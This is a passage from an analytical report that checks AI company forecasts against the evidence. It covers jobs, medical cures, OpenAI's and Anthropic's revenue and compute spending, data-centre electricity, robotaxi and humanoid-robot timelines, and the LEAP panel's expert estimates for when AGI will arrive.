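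This gap is measured relative to employment in the less exposed jobs. If that employment rose from 100 to 110, a 19 percent gap would put employment in the exposed jobs at about 89. Employers could cause such a gap by hiring fewer beginners without laying anyone off, which would match the early part of what Amodei feared. The gap widened by about six points in a year. If it kept widening at that rate, it would reach roughly 41 percent by May 2030, which is less than the half that Amodei mentioned and would apply only to the most exposed jobs.

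It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young workers, the decline would probably be larger at those firms. Interest rates were rising quickly when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

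Another possible explanation is remote work. Many of the screen-based jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Beginners are harder to train at a distance, so employers with remote teams may prefer experienced staff. That preference would produce much the same pattern as AI. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare jobs that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in how much of the work AI can do. If the gap remained, remote work couldn't be the whole explanation.

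Evidence for the wider workforce shows less change. Karger and colleagues cite one study that found the overall mix of occupations broadly stable, and another that found slower job growth but no fall in wages in the most exposed industries. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude. Like the Stanford researchers, however, he found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs. This effect can be missing from unemployment figures, which exclude people who give up looking for work or stay in education.

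The latest national figures are also mixed. Unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, partly because the workforce shrank. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the government lowered its job figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The loss is less alarming than it sounds because, with retirements rising and immigration falling, the economy needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population.

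Layoffs are rare. New claims for unemployment benefit fell to their lowest level in more than 57 years in late November, and there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person in October. But companies are slow to fill those openings. The Straits Times reported that economists attribute this to the smaller workforce and to uncertainty, including about AI. It also reported that young Americans have been virtually locked out of the job market.

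These figures show that Amodei's forecast has not come true in its first 18 months. They are weaker evidence about 2030, because almost all the difference between Korinek and Jones's modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027.

### An end to cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade

In a video for investors released on 10 November 2026, Amodei said he thought cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, that is, before November 2036. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* explains that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. This gave him an obvious reason to describe large benefits, but he had been making similar predictions for two years.

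In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. At Davos in January 2025 he suggested that this might double the human lifespan, and Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025) took this to mean that the doubling could come as soon as 2030. He also said that the physical world and human institutions would hold AI back, and gave clinical trials as an example.

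The November prediction goes further than the essay because it requires the diseases to disappear, which 50 years of normal progress might not achieve. The United States declared its "war on cancer" more than 50 years ago, in 1971. The essay's five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives. If that happens between mid-2027 and mid-2028, as Amodei predicted in June 2026, they end between mid-2032 and mid-2038, a range that includes his new deadline. In July 2026 Amodei told STAT, a medical news site, that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.

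Hassabis was more tentative in 2025 about his hope of curing all disease, saying only that "maybe" AI could help. He has suggested that AI could shorten drug discovery from a decade to weeks. As evidence, he cites AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Chemists can use a protein's structure to help design a molecule that binds to it, but they can't tell from the structure whether changing that protein will cure the patient.

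Drug development takes 10 to 12 years, most of it spent on testing, according to NDTV. A new drug that started development in November 2026 would reach patients between late 2036 and late 2038, after Amodei's deadline. If finding a candidate takes three of the 12 years and AI cut this to a few weeks, nine years of testing would remain, and the drug would arrive around the end of 2035. It would meet the deadline only if the first candidate worked, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

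AI could also shorten the testing. If it predicted better which drugs would work, companies would run fewer failed trials, and they could test many candidates at once. The first Covid-19 vaccines went from design to emergency approval in less than a year, partly because infections were so common that the trials soon had enough cases to compare. But Alzheimer's develops slowly, so a trial of a drug to prevent it may need years to show whether fewer people become ill. Researchers can save time by measuring an early sign of the disease instead, if they have good evidence that changing the sign also prevents the symptoms.

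Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, has called such timelines "complete BS". He said that Vertex had tested about 50 AI companies on 10,000 drug compounds and that none had produced a working drug by itself. This is good evidence about those companies' tools but weaker evidence about future systems. His colleagues' argument about trials is stronger, because it would apply even if AI could design a perfect molecule.

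Even a successful drug may not eliminate a disease. Cheap drugs that lower cholesterol and blood pressure have been available for decades, but heart disease is still the world's leading cause of death, partly because many people who would benefit from these drugs never receive them or stop taking them.

Amodei's prediction should be easier to judge by the end of 2034, although its deadline is almost two years later, in November 2036. Final-stage trials often last several years, and regulators usually need six months to a year to review the results. If cures for all four kinds of illness are to be in general use by the deadline, most of those trials should be finished or nearly finished by the end of 2034.

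## Predictions about revenue, spending and data centres

AI companies also predict their own revenue, spending and electricity use. Outsiders can check these predictions sooner and more exactly than predictions about AGI or medicine, because they specify amounts and dates, and companies have signed contracts for much of the spending. Listed companies publish accounts every quarter, and their shareholders can sue if executives mislead them. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. OpenAI is still private, and most of its projections have become public through leaks.

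### OpenAI's projections to 2030

OpenAI expects its revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. The figures come from a July presentation to investors that the Financial Times saw, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Over those five years OpenAI expects to take in $840 billion and spend $856 billion on computing power. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* adds $262 billion of other costs. In billions of dollars, that gives

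840 − 856 − 262 = −278

The $278 billion shortfall is OpenAI's projected cash burn, which investors or lenders would have to cover. If revenue were 20 percent lower than forecast every year and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $446 billion, or 60 percent more.

OpenAI's planned spending on computing power has changed several times. In February, it told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion, which Tangermann describes as less than half of what it had originally promised (*OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*). In July, the French headline *OpenAI prévoit d'investir 750 milliards de dollars dans des infrastructures d'IA* put the figure at $750 billion. In September, Stan (2026) reported the latest increase, to $856 billion, in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. These figures may not all measure the same thing. The Wall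 Street Journal still put OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion in December, so the $856 billion probably includes spending that OpenAI has planned but not yet contracted for.

OpenAI has raised its revenue forecast too. In January 2026 it was reportedly aiming for $145 billion in 2029. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $36 billion to $350 billion, it would reach about $198 billion that year.

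### Revenue so far

AI companies usually quote a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding the yearly value of active subscriptions to a projection from recent usage. When a company is growing fast, its run rate can be much higher than the revenue it has already earned. OpenAI earned $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $40 billion a year, but its run rate at the end of that quarter was close to $50 billion.

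Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, gives booked revenue instead. The table shows both companies' figures, with Anthropic's 2024 figure calculated from its reported growth.

| Period | OpenAI run rate | Who gave OpenAI's figure | Anthropic booked revenue (company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | Company | $41 million |
| 2024 | $6 billion | Company | About $390 million |
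| 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company | $4.59 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | – | – | $4.73 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | – | – | $11.6 billion |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press reports | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Close to $50 billion at the end | Company | About $17 billion |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources | – |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so Anthropic is now larger than OpenAI by this measure. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

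Figures from unnamed sources need particular care. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, later gave a figure of close to $50 billion for the end of that month. The November figure also comes from unnamed people, and The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

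### How fast OpenAI would have to grow

The $350 billion forecast is for revenue over the whole of 2030. If revenue rises steadily during a year, the total is roughly equal to the run rate in the middle of it. OpenAI's run rate would therefore have to grow from $50 billion at the end of November 2026 to about $350 billion in mid-2030, three years and seven months later. The yearly growth needed is

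(350 / 50)^(1/3.58) − 1 ≈ 0.72, or 72 percent

| Period | Growth in OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 200% |
| 2025 | About 230% |
| First 11 months of 2026 | About 150% |
| October and November 2026 | About zero |
| Needed each year to mid-2030 | 72% |

OpenAI could therefore grow at less than half its 2026 rate and still reach its projection. The task looks harder in dollars, because its run rate rose by about $30 billion in the first 11 months of 2026 but, at 72 percent growth, would have to rise by almost $150 billion between mid-2029 and mid-2030.

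Consumers are unlikely to supply most of that. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so $350 billion would require nearly 1.5 billion subscribers. OpenAI had just over 50 million in early 2026, and its advertising business has reached a run rate of $3 billion. Most of the growth would have to come from companies that pay for AI to do work. OpenAI says its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

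The run rate has not grown recently, and if it stayed at $50 billion for another six months, the yearly growth needed would rise to 88 percent. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of the Journal's report, the November figure was nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. The report attributes the shortfall mainly to the weak reception of GPT-6.2.

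OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027 will be much harder to meet than the one for 2030. The company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). To average $105 billion over the year, the run rate would have to roughly double by the summer and exceed $150 billion by December. OpenAI could miss the 2027 forecast badly and still meet the 2030 one, but it would need to raise more money in the meantime.

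### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic's orders for computing power are the best guide to its expectations. Its prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half is due through 2030, and that Anthropic has made further agreements worth $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed dollar commitments. Some payments continue until 2045.

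Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the amount Anthropic owes in the year to September 2027 as $70.7 billion, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, it would owe about $117 billion a year on average. Anthropic must therefore expect much higher revenue or more money from investors.

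Anthropic would not need to keep growing as fast as it did in early 2026. Its revenue rose by more than 140 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. At the slower rate, its annualized revenue would reach $117 billion within six months, although it would also have to pay its staff and other costs. Anthropic warned investors that its growth could slow, but it also cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI would have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and suggested that this was probably too low.

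Anthropic's finances are healthier than its reported net loss suggests. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and this debt grew on paper as the company's value rose. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was only $693 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in that period and had $131 billion on hand.

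### Spending forecasts that companies can fulfil themselves

A company can make its own spending forecast come true by placing orders. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta give investors yearly guidance on capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and chips. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined guidance for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from just over $640 billion in January.

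The table compares the guidance with what each company spent in the third quarter. Free cash flow is the cash a company generates from its operations minus its capital expenditure.

| Company | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October | Spent in third quarter | Free cash flow in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
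| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | About $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. All four had spent about 70 percent of the year's planned total by the end of September, so they will probably finish close to their guidance.

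By late October the companies had described their plans for 2027 only in general terms. Bank of America estimates that capital expenditure by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1.163 trillion that year and exceed the cash from their businesses by about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX has published a plan to raise investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027 to expand the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times article.

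Nvidia's forecasts depend on these plans, because its revenue comes largely from other companies' capital expenditure. In November it raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next financial year from 70 to 75 percent and predicted sales of $130 billion for the current quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'*. It has also committed to $518 billion in purchases of its own, so it would still have bills to pay if orders fell.

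Nvidia's best-known long-range forecast, from August 2025, is $3 trillion to $4 trillion of AI infrastructure spending by the end of the decade. How much growth this requires depends on whether it is a running total or a yearly rate. If Bank of America is right about 2027, capital expenditure by the largest operators would total about $2.3 trillion for 2025 to 2027. The running total would then reach $3 trillion in 2028 even if their annual spending stopped growing after 2027. For yearly spending to reach $3 trillion in 2030, they would have to spend more than two and a half times as much that year as in 2027, unless other companies made up the difference.

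OpenAI can choose to lease a data centre, but its revenue depends on whether customers pay for what the data centre produces. A company's record of meeting spending targets is therefore weak evidence that it will meet its revenue forecasts.

### Electricity

AI companies often measure computing capacity by the power it draws. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. According to the memo that Tangermann describes, OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, which requires capacity to grow about 74 percent a year.

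OpenAI aimed to have 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States by 2029, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that the company declared success years early. But OpenAI was counting contracted capacity, including three gigawatts from the previous 90 days, and much of it still has to be built. In August it leased a whole 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). It has also dropped a site in Norway and paused a British project because of high energy costs.

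OpenAI's reported ambition of 250 gigawatts by 2033 is far larger and less certain. ITC.ua's *К 2033 году OpenAI планирует потреблять энергии больше, чем Индия* takes the figure from an analyst's post on X and adds that Altman had spoken of such plans earlier. OpenAI would have to double its capacity every year after 2030 to reach it, and would then need more power than India uses now. The site's figure for India, 223 gigawatts, matches the country's average electricity use, though the site calls it installed capacity.

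The consulting firm Bain expects the world to add at least 150 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 at a cost of $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion, according to More's *Nvidia stock could hit $500 by 2030*. That is $33 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt, so 250 gigawatts would cost roughly $8 trillion to $11 trillion, about ten times what OpenAI plans to spend on computing power through 2030.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has a lower forecast for the whole industry. Its main projection in 2025 was that data centres worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. One gigawatt running continuously uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. The table assumes AI data centres draw 80 percent of full capacity on average.

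| Plan or forecast | Electricity use per year | Compared with the IEA's 2030 total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 30 gigawatts by 2030 | 210 terawatt-hours | 22% |
| OpenAI, 250 gigawatts by 2033 | 1,750 terawatt-hours | 185% |
| Bain, 150 additional gigawatts by 2030 | 1,050 terawatt-hours | 111% |

OpenAI's plan for 2030 could fit within the IEA's projection, but the company would use more than a fifth of all data-centre electricity. Bain's forecast doesn't fit, since the new capacity alone would use more than the IEA expects all data centres to use. The IEA's projection may be too low, because it predates the spending increases of 2026. Shortages of chips and power may also delay construction.

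### Whether spending is running ahead of demand

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion on capital expenditure. People who think AI investment is a bubble point to gaps like this. The comparison leaves out income from other AI products, and a data centre earns revenue for years after its owner pays for it, but the owners are still building for customers that mostly don't exist yet.

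The companies building data centres are also running out of spare cash. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations brought in $144 billion more than they spent on capital expenditure. A year later that surplus had shrunk to $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares, and Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion. After the companies reported their results in late October, they lost $900 billion in market value in one day.

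Some of the demand for computing comes from companies that the sellers finance. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic alongside its share offering, and Anthropic has large computing contracts with Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also has paying customers, so this isn't necessarily a sign of weak demand. But if investors became less willing to fund AI companies, cloud providers could lose revenue while their investments fell in value. Cloud and chip companies, including Oracle and Nvidia, also depend on OpenAI as a major customer. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 10 percent the day after the Journal reported OpenAI's missed target, and Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* describes falls across the chip industry.

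Companies that are still building data centres reply that customers want more computing power than they can supply. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and that Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39 percent to $46 billion. Together, the two businesses are bringing in about $114 billion a year more revenue than a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet spent $308 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026. If those assets last five years on average, they cost about $62 billion a year before electricity and staff. The new revenue could cover that, although some of it comes from AI companies spending investors' money.

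Friar and Altman argue that more computing power produces more revenue. Their evidence, set out in The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, is that OpenAI had a revenue run rate of about $10 billion per gigawatt of capacity in each year from 2023 to 2025. At that ratio, 30 gigawatts would give about $300 billion, not far below the $350 billion OpenAI projects for 2030. But the pattern could also have arisen because OpenAI bought more computing power to serve a growing number of customers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's sales seem to have stalled because of the quality of a model rather than a shortage of capacity, which counts against Altman's view that computing power is the key to revenue.

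That stall is weaker evidence about demand for AI as a whole, because data centres would be just as busy if OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If its results show that growth slowed instead, the bubble argument will be considerably stronger, because customers will have become more cautious about both companies.

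## Predictions about driverless cars and humanoid robots

A company can meet a spending forecast by placing orders, but to put driverless taxis on the road it also has to make the cars safe, get permission and build enough of them. Technology companies and carmakers have been predicting for more than a decade when they would have driverless cars on the road, which gives us the longest record of AI deployment forecasts whose dates have passed. The companies missed most of their deadlines by years, although driverless taxis now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities.

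### Musk's dates for Tesla

Musk, who runs Tesla as well as xAI, has made more dated predictions than anyone else. The table lists the main ones since 2015. A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi.

| Date of statement | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | End of 2017 | Missed |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls | End of 2017 | Missed |
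| April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed, with none in service |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving | End of 2023 | Missed, as drivers still had to supervise |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised paid rides in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Rides began, but with a safety monitor in each car |
| June 2025 | A car drives itself from the factory to a customer | 28 June 2025 | Met |
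| July 2025 | Robotaxi rides for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | Not yet due |

The one prediction Musk met was that a single car would make a single trip later the same month. He missed by the widest margins when he predicted large numbers of cars or people, though he called coverage of half the population a goal and said it depended on regulators. In 2024, a judge dismissed an investor lawsuit against Tesla over his statements about autonomy, accepting that they were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism.

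His forecast for the end of 2026 will probably fail too. In November Tesla ran driverless taxis in five cities in Texas and three in Florida. Even if it served every resident of both states, it would reach only about 16 percent of Americans.

Tesla has nevertheless made progress this year. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars seemed at last to be running without supervision. The fleet's unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this total may include supervised driving.

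Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless cars in late May and 1,507 in mid-November, slightly more than Waymo. Registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers. Even if all of Tesla's were, they would be 0.15 percent of the million that Musk predicted for 2020.

### Lyft, Ford and General Motors

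Other companies were just as optimistic. In 2016 John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that most Lyft rides would be in autonomous cars by 2021 and that private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* counts both as failures, but it lists only missed predictions, so it can't show how often such forecasts come true. Ford planned to have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing service by 2021, but its partner Argo AI closed in 2022. General Motors aimed to launch robotaxis in 2019. It stopped funding them in 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

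These three companies predicted dates within about two years of each other, and all were wrong. Agreement among rivals was poor evidence that the dates were right, perhaps because the companies were watching the same demonstrations and one another. The same caution applies to the AI companies that now agree on 2027 or 2028.

More recent targets are smaller. Uber plans to have 700 robotaxis on its app by the end of 2026 and 2,000 a year later, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

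### Waymo's slower rollout

Alphabet's Waymo also began by predicting dates that were too early. In 2012, when it was still a Google project, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use its cars within five years. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of Phoenix. In 2018, it announced it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day.

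In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, forecast that the company would provide more than a million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
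| February 2026 | 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 |
| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Over 1,000,000 |

Mawakana's forecast was reasonable when she made it. Rides rose tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. At that rate they would have reached a million in October, but the published figure stopped rising.

Waymo may be providing many more rides than it says. FutureSearch (2026), a company that makes forecasts with AI, estimates the true number at 550,000 to 700,000 a week because the fleet and its mileage have grown since spring. State data are firmer but cover only California. They show about 357,000 rides a week in September, a record and 50 percent more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But Mawakana's forecast required national growth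 of 150 percent in less than 11 months, so Waymo will almost certainly miss it.

Waymo expands one city at a time. It maps the streets, tests the cars with staff on board and then admits riders gradually. It operated in six metropolitan areas in February. By September it had reached 14 cities after adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It now serves 15.

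### From demonstration to deployment

In October 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in a Google car with no steering wheel. Driverless service did not open to the public until five years later, and then only in part of one city.

A demonstration mostly tests common situations. Suppose a car gets into difficulty once every 1,000 miles. It would complete about 99 out of 100 ten-mile demonstrations without trouble. But Waymo's fleet was driving about 6 million miles a week in late November, according to FutureSearch, and at that rate it would get into difficulty about 6,000 times a week.

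Safety depends on much rarer events. Human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles in the areas where Waymo operates. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 82 percent lower, at one every 1.5 million miles, based on the company's own data to June 2026. Developers can't foresee every dangerous situation, and fixing one example may not fix the rest. After Waymo's cars drove improperly near stopped school buses in Austin, the company updated its software, but Mawakana said the update was not a complete fix because each encounter with a bus is different.

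Proving that a car is safe also requires driving it very long distances. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. Over 240 million miles, average drivers would cause about three deaths, and the chance of none would be *e*⁻³, or 5 percent. A company's cars would therefore have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are safer than average drivers. Waymo passed that distance in the second quarter of 2026, 17 years after Google began the project. Tesla's 10 million miles are enough for a useful comparison of injuries but not of deaths.

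Regulators decide where driverless cars may go. One fault can affect the whole fleet because every car runs much the same software, whereas a human driver who made the same mistake might lose only their own licence. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

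Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The federal safety regulator has sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the car meets national standards, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

Even with permission, a company needs cars, depots, chargers and staff. Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (UA.News, 2026), but its November recall filings covered fewer than 4,500. In California, its cars need help from remote staff about once every 200 miles and drive almost half their miles without a passenger. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's division for experimental businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

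### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage than driverless cars, but their makers have set targets as ambitious as those set for robotaxis a decade ago.

| Company | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Several thousand Optimus robots doing useful work | End of 2025 (missed) |
| UBTech, China | Capacity to build 10,000 robots a year | 2027 |
| Tesla | 20,000 Optimus robots a week | End of 2027 |
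| Figure, US | 100,000 robots shipped | About early 2029 |
| Tesla | A million Optimus robots a year | 2030 |
| Tesla, Musk's pay award | A million robots delivered and a million robotaxis in service | 2035 |

In January 2026 Musk admitted that Tesla was not yet using Optimus in its factories in any material way. In October the company started production on a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year. No outside customer has received a robot. Tesla has not said how many it has built, and the first ones go to an internal training programme where they practise tasks and collect data, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

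ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Musk aims to produce 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027. That is more than half the rate at which Tesla now makes cars. He also told investors to expect the first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 and no large sales that year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that production depends on whichever of about 10,000 parts is in shortest supply, and that the hands are the hardest to get right. If Tesla reaches 20,000 a week, it will have to use most of the robots itself or find buyers quickly in 2028.

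The pay award that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025 implies a much slower schedule. It gives Musk ten years to deliver a million robots, which would take only 50 weeks at 20,000 a week. The award could be worth about $1 trillion to him if he also meets targets for profit and market value. Its robotaxi target is harder to reach from today's numbers, because the fleet would have to double about every 11 months until 2035, starting from the 1,507 cars registered in Texas. Tesla plans to extend its Berlin factory, and the extension could make up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, so Tesla might have enough cars well before it has permission to run them.

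Figure and UBTech have put robots to work in factories, but on a small scale. Figure said in 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about 11 months. They ran for about 1,250 hours, less than a full-time employee works in a year. UBTech, whose customers include carmakers, expected to deliver about 500 industrial humanoids in 2025. As with data centres, a target for factory capacity is weak evidence of demand.

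### Whether software agents will face the same delay

AI agents will probably spread faster than driverless cars. A company can copy software at almost no cost and deliver it to millions of customers in a day. People can also undo many of an agent's mistakes, for example by restoring an earlier version of the code. Above all, agents are useful even while people still supervise them. A programmer who takes an hour to check what would have been a day's work saves most of the day, whereas a driver who must watch the road saves no working time. This helps explain why programmers adopted agents so quickly.

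Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. He expected that in 2020 a software update would let a million suitable Teslas already on the road drive themselves. The forecast failed because the software wasn't reliable enough, and agents have the same problem.

Rare failures matter most when an agent can do something irreversible, such as sending a payment or approving a medicine. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake, much as Waymo's cars can all have the same fault. People also try to trick agents by hiding instructions in emails and web pages, a problem drivers seldom face. Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers, but few employers know how often their staff make serious mistakes, so it would be hard to show that an agent makes fewer.

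The delay is therefore likely to vary with the type of work. OpenAI's automated researcher would mostly write code and run experiments that it could repeat, so the record of driverless cars is a weak reason to doubt the March 2028 target. That record is a stronger reason to doubt Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment, because employers would have to let agents do much of the work without close supervision. But the agents might not need to be flawless. Waymo's cars in California need no drivers, even though remote staff step in about four times per 100 rides. Agents could replace many office workers under a similar arrangement if they reliably stopped and asked for help before making a serious mistake.

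## What independent forecasters expect

Several groups outside the AI companies forecast when AI will match or overtake people. Some survey experts, some combine many people's predictions, and some build mathematical models of AI progress. Their central dates range from 2027 to after 2050. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, the small research group that wrote *AI 2027*, and are at least as early as most company leaders' dates.

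### The LEAP panel: AGI around mid-century

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has been questioning the same group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about AI since the summer of 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question on AGI.

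LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. The AI must outperform professionals in the top tenth of their field at 90 percent of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article comparing AI forecasts.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute also asked when this would happen, assuming it does, and the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

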